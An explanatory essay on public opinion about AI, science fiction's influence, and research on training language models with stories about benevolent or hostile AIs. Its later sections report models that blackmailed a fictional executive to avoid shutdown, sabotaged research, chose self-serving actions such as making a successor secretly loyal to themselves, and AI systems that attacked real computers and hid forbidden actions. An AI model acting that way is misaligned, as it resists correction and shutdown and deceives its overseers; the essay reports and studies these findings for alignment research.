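Most of these surveys ask about AI in general, but for *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom to react to eight familiar stories about it. Four were hopes that AI would help people live much longer, free them from work, satisfy their desires for entertainment and company, or give them power over their enemies. The other four were matching fears that people who lived for centuries might lose their humanity, people freed from work might become useless, people with perfect artificial friends might stop needing one another, and powerful machines might turn on their owners.

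Although the descriptions of the four hopes were meant to be attractive, two of them worried more people than they excited. The exceptions were the hopes for a longer life and an easier one. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies and governments, and others thought technology would develop regardless.

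As in 2019, health comes first and people have little enthusiasm for artificial company, although millions now use companion apps. The comparison is rough because Cave and colleagues asked Britons to react to stories, while Anthropic asked Americans to choose from a list.

The biggest change is that people can now judge AI from experience. In 2019, only 42% of the British respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it meant robots. People with that idea of AI had little to base their views on except films and news reports. Many people can now think of a chatbot that helped with a letter, or an employer who stopped hiring junior staff. If fiction fills gaps in people's knowledge, it should have influenced general attitudes more in 2019 than it does today. It could still influence what people think about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

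### Science-fiction viewing and attitudes

In the 1970s the communication scholar George Gerbner proposed cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as television presents it. Applied to AI, the theory implies that people who have seen many films about murderous robots should be more afraid of real ones.

S. Shyam Sundar, Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung found the opposite in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016). They asked 379 older Americans (average age 66) which robots they remembered from films and how they felt about robots in general. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about them. People who recalled robots that looked human or aroused sympathy also had more positive attitudes.

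In a later study, *Great Expectations?* (2019), Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer also found that the kind of robot mattered. They interviewed 13 people and then surveyed 433 online. Respondents who knew more fictional robots that they considered bad were more likely to expect real robots to threaten humanity. Those with more experience of robots in the media also tended to have high expectations of what real robots could do, and people with such expectations were more likely to think robots would become part of daily life. Fiction may therefore do more to convince people that machines will be capable than to shape their views on whether machines will be kind.

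Neither study can show that people saw the films before they formed their attitudes. People who fear robots might avoid films about them, or forget the ones they have seen, which would produce the pattern Sundar and colleagues found even if the films changed no one's mind. An interest in technology could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to like machines.

An invented example shows how large a difference this last possibility could create. Suppose a survey includes 500 technology enthusiasts and 500 other people, and that science fiction films don't affect anyone's opinion of AI. Of the enthusiasts, 80% watch science fiction and 80% like AI. Of the others, 20% watch it and 20% like AI. Within each group, viewers and non-viewers like AI equally often. When the groups are combined, 400 of the 500 viewers are enthusiasts, and 340 viewers (68%) like AI, compared with 160 (32%)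 of the 500 non-viewers. The 36-point gap exists only because enthusiasts are more likely both to watch science fiction and to like AI.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people about their interest in technology and comparing those with similar answers, but they can never be sure they have asked about everything that matters. Random assignment avoids the problem because the group each person is placed in doesn't depend on their prior enthusiasm.

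### Experiments with stories, reminders and headlines

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether reading a story about a robot makes it less unsettling. Robots that look nearly human often unsettle people, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Just over seventy people met the Telenoid, a small, pale android with a human face and stumps for arms. Beforehand, some read a short science-fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet about it, and the rest read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did, and they also saw it as more human. Mara and Appel think the story helped them make sense of something that would otherwise have been disturbing.

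The comparison with the leaflet is the best feature of the design, because it suggests that the story had an effect that information alone did not. The main weakness is the small sample. With about 24 people in each group, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which psychologists consider a large effect. Small experiments that do find a difference also tend to overestimate it. And people who feel less uneasy about one odd-looking robot minutes after reading about it have not necessarily changed their minds about robots in the workplace.

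Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) describes a survey experiment on Americans' views of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents who had seen a greater number of frightening films featuring armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this link among the most devoted science-fiction viewers.

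The experiment randomized only the reminder, not which films people had seen, so the link between films and opposition has the same weakness as the surveys of robot fans. The experiment does show that a film someone has already seen can influence their opinion more when it is fresh in their mind. Campaigners who call these weapons "killer robots" may benefit from this, but mainly with people who already know the films well. The same might be true for lab leaders who mention the Culture, but far fewer voters have read Banks than have seen a *Terminator* film.

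Descriptions of a machine's character can also affect how people experience it. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The descriptions did not reflect any difference between the chatbots. People who believed that the AI cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. People were also more likely to believe the caring description than the manipulative one. About 88% of those who read the caring description accepted it, compared with 44% of those who read the manipulative one.

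This is probably the closest experimental evidence for what Altman hoped to gain from Scarlett Johansson's voice, since a friendly introduction made the same kind of product seem better. However, Pataranutaporn and colleagues assigned only the descriptions at random. People decided for themselves whether to believe them, and trusting people may be both more willing to believe in a caring machine and more generous in rating it. The participants were also judging a chatbot they had just used, and someone who likes an assistant can still want strict laws for the company that makes it.

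For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published their plans before collecting the data. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried respondents much more throughout.

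Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that frightening talk of superintelligence does not distract the public from present problems, although critics of the labs often argue that both frightening and hopeful talk do. People can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. Hopes could plausibly work the same way, so an essay about curing cancer might make readers more hopeful about medicine without reducing their fears for their jobs. That would fit the many people who tell Pew and Ipsos that they are both excited and concerned.

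We can't learn much from these experiments about how long the effects last. Mara and Appel's participants met the robot soon after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to the headlines within the same survey. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that fiction can have a delayed effect. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter asked 81 people to read a story, one version of which contained false claims about the real world. Readers tended to believe these claims, and those questioned two weeks later believed them more than those questioned immediately. A likely reason is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story.

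If the influence of stories about AI also grows over two weeks, a survey taken straight after a film could underestimate it. But two weeks is a short time, and people absorb an undisputed claim more easily than a forecast about superintelligence. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads a hopeful essay about AI will probably see a report about layoffs within days, so an experiment that shows people one message and no reply to it measures the message's effect under the best conditions.

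### Whether the labs' optimism has spread

Altman and Amodei published their essays in the autumn of 2024. If the essays had made the public more hopeful, Americans should have become more excited about AI afterward. Pew Research Center has asked about excitement and concern every year since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives its results as percentages of US adults.

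| Year | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

Excitement did not rise after the essays appeared. Pew's samples are large enough that a rise of three points or so would probably have shown up. The big change came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and while well-known researchers were warning in public that AI could cause human extinction. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the jump came later.)

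The essays may still have had an effect. Excitement might have fallen further without them, or they may have reassured a small audience of investors and officials that a national survey can't detect. Few Americans are likely to have read Amodei's 14,000-word essay, but the labs' leaders also repeat their promises in interviews and advertisements. If those promises had reached and persuaded the whole country, national surveys should show some sign of it.

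The labs have had more success in convincing people that AI will be powerful. A remarkable 39% of the public expects a Nobel-level discovery within about four years. YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also found large hopes alongside growing alarm, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Much of the public seems to agree with the lab leaders about how much AI will change but disagree about whether the change will be good for them, just as far more Americans in the 1950s came to believe in a Moon rocket than wanted to ride in one.

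The public may have believed lab leaders' warnings about jobs more than the labs would like. TechSpot connects the fears in rich countries with Amodei's prediction that AI would take mostly white-collar jobs, and Altman wrote in 2025 that whole classes of jobs would disappear. Both men expected the gains to be large enough to compensate people. The surveys show widespread belief in the job losses, but TechSpot reports that more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to close it. Voters who expect the lost jobs but not the shared wealth have a coherent reason to oppose AI, even though both forecasts make it sound impressive.

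In Pew's 37-country survey, people who had heard more about AI were also more worried about its effect on jobs. This counts against the view that better information would win the public over. The pattern may partly reflect who hears most about AI, since office workers in rich countries read more about it and also do the kind of work it threatens.

Direct use of AI may also shape people's opinions, but not in one consistent direction. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57% of people in the Gallup survey had never used AI, yet positive feelings predominated in nearly every country. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", as quoted in Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Quinnipiac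 likewise found that people in the United States were using AI more over time and liking it less.

This pattern between countries does not show that using AI makes a person afraid of it. Within each country, users could still be more hopeful than non-users. Anthropic's staff, for example, presumably use AI more than almost anyone, and they have very high expectations of it. Differences in wealth may also help explain the pattern, since rich countries have more office workers with something to lose, and poorer countries have more people who could gain a tutor or medical advice they could not otherwise afford. To test how using AI changes opinions, a researcher would have to give free access to a random half of a group of non-users and survey everyone again several months later.

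In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude users from 159 countries described their experiences with AI. An American freelancer said that Claude had helped them get a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A technical support worker said that their employer had laid them off and replaced them with an AI system. Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm mostly coexist within the same person. The participants were already customers and chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of how common each experience is among the general public. The answers do show that many people can now judge the labs' promises against something that has happened to them. Events as serious as a diagnosis or a layoff probably affect people's expectations more than any novel or essay does.

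Distrust of AI companies gives people a further reason to discount good news. Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of respondents in Anthropic's survey of the American public trusted AI companies to make key decisions about AI. Stanford HAI found that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Yet more Americans feared that federal regulation would not go far enough (41%) than that it would go too far (27%).

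Distrust can also explain why the labs' warnings seem to persuade people more than their promises do. A company has an obvious motive to say its product will cure cancer, but saying the product will destroy jobs seems to go against its own interest. An experiment could test this explanation by giving people the same passage about cures from *Machines of Loving Grace* and telling some that the head of an AI lab wrote it and others that a university biologist did. If only the second group became more hopeful, the labs' trouble persuading people would be due more to who makes the promises than to their content.

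## Hopeful AI stories written to influence people and train models

Most of the stories that psychologists and pollsters ask about come from novelists and film studios who wanted to entertain people, and any effect on public opinion was incidental. Some organisations commission hopeful fiction specifically to change what people expect or try to build. AI researchers have recently begun commissioning it to train language models, which may learn from stories how an AI is supposed to behave.

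### Programmes for human readers

Project Hieroglyph grew out of an exchange at a 2011 conference. The novelist Neal Stephenson complained that society no longer managed anything as big as the 1960s space programme, and Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, told him that science-fiction writers were the ones slacking off. The following year the university opened the Center for Science and the Imagination, which ran the project. Stephenson used "hieroglyph" to mean a simple fictional invention that everyone recognises, such as Asimov's robots or Gibson's cyberspace. He thought a hieroglyph could give engineers in a large organisation a shared picture of what their separate tasks were for. The project asked for stories about technologies that somebody could build within a single career, and discouraged stories about hackers, hyperspace and holocausts.

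The main product was *Hieroglyph* (2014), an anthology of seventeen stories, few of them about AI. Stephenson's story describes a steel tower twenty kilometres tall, which he worked out with a structural engineer at the university. The tower is a diegetic prototype in Kirby's sense, created deliberately, but nobody has built it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, asked for stories about AGI in particular. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the year 2045. In each entry, AGI had to have existed for at least five years, there had to have been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future had to look bright. Each team wrote a year-by-year timeline, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions about how its world worked. The institute hoped that picturing a good future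 in detail would help people steer towards one, and it later made a podcast series about some of the winning worlds.

The rules required a happy outcome, so the entries aren't evidence that one is likely. The required timeline was still useful, because teams had to fill in every year up to 2045 and couldn't begin, as Banks does, thousands of years after the machines turned out to be kind.

The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt introduced the phrase in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk, meaning the chance that something makes humanity's prospects much better. The programme publishes a podcast and scenarios, including one about a world that develops the controllable tool AI that Tegmark recommends. The programme's director, Beatrice Erkers,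 describes its work as circulating "more constructive visions of the future". Amodei gave a similar reason for writing *Machines of Loving Grace*.

None of the three programmes appears to have published a comparison of people who took part or read the results with similar people who did neither. The contest would have been fairly easy to evaluate. The institute could have sent the winning worlds to a random half of a few thousand volunteers, then asked all of them a year later what they expected from AI and whether they had changed jobs, given money or written to a politician. Without such a comparison, the number of stories and podcast episodes measures only how much the programmes produced.

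In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), Erkers asked the novelists Ada Palmer and Ken Liu why people's imaginations keep returning to empire and catastrophe. Palmer, also a historian, answered that empire is easy to write about because a few characters hold all the power. A republic with 52 interlocking political offices is much harder, and she invited doubters to try writing fiction about the European Union. Banks, too, wrote more about the Culture's secret agents than about its voters. A writer describing a good future with AI may therefore put a wise machine or a heroic founder in charge simply because it makes a better plot.

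Liu is most wary of stories that make a future look inevitable. He argues that people use history to make an exercise of power look legitimate, as Venice did when it stole St Mark's body from Alexandria to prove itself a great Christian city. Someone transforming society today can dismiss complaints by claiming to be "just an agent of history". Palmer added that believing you have no choice is one way to accept what you are doing. A commissioned vision of 2045 could serve the same purpose if readers took it for a forecast, although the contest's timelines at least showed people and governments making decisions along the way.

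Hopeful writers can also be hopeful about the wrong things. Palmer cites Petrarch, the fourteenth-century Italian poet, who thought war would be easier to end than plague, but humanity has since made more progress against plague. Amodei's essay fits this history fairly well, since he is confident about curing diseases and tentative about politics. Liu thinks the trouble over jobs began long before AI. In his account, companies spent decades turning customer service from a respected profession into reading scripts, which made the workers easy to replace with language models. If he is right, cheerful stories about better machines will do little for people whose main complaint is that their work lost its meaning and dignity.

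### How a language model learns what an AI is like

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet and books, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word or piece more likely. After hundreds of billions of predictions or more, the model can continue almost any kind of text. In post-training, the developers adjust it further by showing it examples of good conversations and rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate highly. This teaches it to write consistently as one character, the helpful assistant.

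If a model is given a passage in which engineers tell a computer that they will switch it off at midnight, the likely continuation depends on the kind of text. The computer would switch off in a maintenance manual, but in a novel it would probably lock the doors. A model trained on many such novels will learn that resistance is a likely continuation. If its developers later tell it that it is an AI, let it operate a company's email and threaten to shut it down, its situation will look a lot like the start of that novel, except that it can now continue the story by taking actions.

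People who study this possibility often call it hyperstition, a word that British theorists coined in the 1990s for a fiction that makes itself true. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a loop in which people write stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how AI systems behave. It estimates that one to ten researchers work on this full-time. Sociologists of expectations make a similar claim about forecasts, but forecasts have to work through investors and engineers, who can decide whether to believe them.

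In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried that the many stories about AI rebellion in models' training data "could inadvertently shape their priors or expectations about their own behavior" and so cause them to rebel. A model might also acquire a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. He presented this as one of several strange things that could go wrong, along with a model concluding that it was playing a video game whose goal was to defeat everybody else. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters in pretraining and post-training mostly selects among them, which would make it important which characters are available.

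### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers can test how particular texts affect a language model by training several copies that differ only in their training data. They can't do the same with a person, for example by removing *The War of the Worlds* from Robert Goddard's childhood to see whether he still builds rockets. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison using models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, pretrained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

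The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or mentioned hostile machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the main collection, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved badly or well. The invented documents made up about 1% of these models' training text. The researchers used other models to generate nearly 15 million of these documents.

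To test the results, the team wrote 4,174 questions that each offered an AI two courses of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The bad choice was always tempting because it would help the AI survive or gain resources. For 2,671 questions, based on articles about AI safety, the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

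The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The last column shows the results after all the models had gone through the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
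| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

A model that picked answers at random would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that bad examples make a model worse, since the model may only have been closer to guessing. The scores of 74% and 68% are much better evidence because they are well above chance. The models that read about good AIs chose the bad action far less often, even on the textbook questions.

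The 21% is the most surprising result, because it means that a model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved after post-training than one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier to train away behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. When the same kind of documents came at the end, the damage lasted. These results make it hard to argue that novelists endanger the world by writing about rebellious machines. Removing writing about AI also helped much less than adding good examples, so a lab worried about stories like HAL's could keep them in the training text and add examples of well-behaved AIs.

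These results concern writing about AI in general. The filter removed news and technical papers as well as novels, including some papers in which safety researchers warned about how AIs might deceive people. The invented documents included science-fiction passages and film plots, but also news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. To learn whether stories work, the team needed a collection made up only of stories.

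### Five thousand novels and a benevolent angel

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook, who runs a project called Hyperstition AI, for "approximately five thousand novels about AI going well". The blog's readers sent in about 200 plots, but most lacked enough of a beginning, middle and end for a model to follow. According to *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook's first progress report, the models that wrote the novels were also bad at stopping at the right point. He therefore gave them plots from existing works and added three randomly chosen storytelling conventions to each for variety. In the new *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has an AI companion that stays helpful to the end.

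Silverbook then produced 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings who are always good to humanity. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave. The AI researchers Alex Turner and Alex Cloud came up with the idea as a way to avoid the word "AI" and the associations models had already learned for it. Researchers would train a model on stories about a being with an invented name, then tell the model that it was one of those beings. Some principles were awkward to dramatise because they seemed to need extreme villains, such as a very racist character in a story against racism, or what Silverbook called "Doctor Apocalypse" in one about preventing human extinction.

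Tice and colleagues tested both collections, using 5,219 of the long rewritten stories and 28,872 of the angel stories. The fiction did far worse than their own documents about AIs in dangerous situations. When the researchers told the model it was the kind of being described in the angel stories, training on those stories lowered the rate of bad choices below that of a model trained on ordinary text. But the story-trained models were also trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, which lowers the rate by itself.

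Stories may have done worse because they spend much of their length on scenery, plot and other characters. The more direct documents also had an unfair advantage. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 of them for each article question, which in effect prepared the model trained on them for the test. The models trained on fiction had to generalize from stories, such as one about Huckleberry Finn's companion, to dilemmas such as what to do about a secret plan to disable an AI's successor. The team also thinks that a model of this size may be too weak to generalize that far. A fairer comparison would put the same dilemmas into both stories and direct documents of equal length.

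In his second report, *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook called the results mildly positive but became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better, and he compared models to babies, who prefer very simple plots. He also doubted that anyone should tell a working AI that it is an angel, since that would mislead it about what it is. Features that make a novel good for people, such as ambiguity and a tempting villain, may not help a small model and may even harm it.

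His original plan was more ambitious. Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* proposed publishing so many friendly stories that future models would be trained on them by accident. He hoped readers would pay about two dollars each for the computing needed to generate a book. The two collections came to about a billion tokens, a tiny share of the several trillion a lab collects, so they would probably make little difference unless the lab chose to use them. But the experiment suggests that a small amount can matter a good deal if it is added at the right moment. Models trained on the good documents only at the end saw a tenth as many as models trained on them throughout, and behaved equally well after post-training.

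Other groups have noticed that the method would work for any set of values. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offers $5,000 in prizes for the best essays and stories about AIs that protect animals and other sentient beings. Its organisers plan to give the collection to AI labs as training data. They treat it as established that depictions of aligned AIs make models more aligned towards humans, which is too confident given how poorly the long stories did. Tice and colleagues warn that people with bad aims could use the method too, though they note that the same is true of post-training.

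### Anthropic's stories for Claude

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests reads company emails that show an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

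Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools such as email on its own. They think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. That fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how another AI would.

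The researchers then had a model write openly fictional stories about an AI that follows the constitution. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. They trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories. Training on a larger mixture of stories and factual-sounding documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

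Another set of about 12,000 stories gave the AI something like good mental health. The narration describes its thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm during a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues believe fiction helps because a narrator can describe an action and give the reasons for it. They don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. It would help to train one model on stories about emotionally healthy people, and another on stories about AIs who are kind but never reflect on it.

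Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma took less text than training on the stories and left less misbehaviour, though the comparison is rough because the starting points and some of the tests differed. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests. About ten times as much material that closely resembled the tests, but lacked careful moral reasoning, reduced it only to 15%. The methods worked well together. The benefit of the documents about the constitution also survived when the researchers put a small Claude model through further training with rewards.

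Anthropic has applied the techniques in the study to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, so a leading lab now uses benevolent-AI fiction as training material. This is a real effect of stories on AI, but it isn't evidence of where the lab's ambitions came from. Anthropic wrote down how it wanted Claude to behave and then had a model turn this into fiction, so the lab's goals shaped the stories, and the method doesn't depend on anyone at the company having read Banks.

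### Whether evil-AI stories caused the blackmail

Anthropic went further when it publicised the research, writing that it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, objects that the study is mostly about training a model on good reasoning, and argues that the company has a pattern of promoting the hyperstition theory without naming it.

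The critic is right that a successful fix doesn't show what caused the problem. Stories about good AIs may reduce blackmail because stories about evil AIs caused it, or because the model had never learned what to do in such a situation and any clear guidance would have helped. Anthropic can fairly reply that the stories changed the model's behaviour without mentioning blackmail, which shows that the model's general expectations about AIs matter. The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause, as Tice and colleagues did when they filtered text about AI out of the training data. Bad choices fell from 45% to 31%, and after post-training the gap was only six points. If a frontier model behaved the same way, old stories would explain some of its misconduct but not most of it. Labs also have an interest in this explanation, since it puts part of the blame on novelists.

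Neither study covers the most capable models of late 2026. Tice and colleagues asked their small models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from giving an AI weeks of work and a company's passwords. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so they could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. Other public models of similar size, which had not been trained on the special documents, chose the bad action on 8% to 19% of the article questions after their own post-training. The lowest of these scores is slightly better than the 9% for the model trained on documents about good AIs, so fuller ordinary training may achieve much the same result. Training on documents about good AIs also failed to protect models from a known problem in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code,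 makes a model behave worse in general.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, and with a few invented scenarios. Another weakness they found was that, after training, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. Someone reading a novel can similarly know what its hero would do without intending to do the same. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

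Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, described the limits of such methods in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked the computers of real people and organisations, and had tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Lindsey's team now spends much of its time working out why. This is getting harder because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a model that has learned to sound like a kind AI in a story could be reasoning quite differently in the steps nobody can read.
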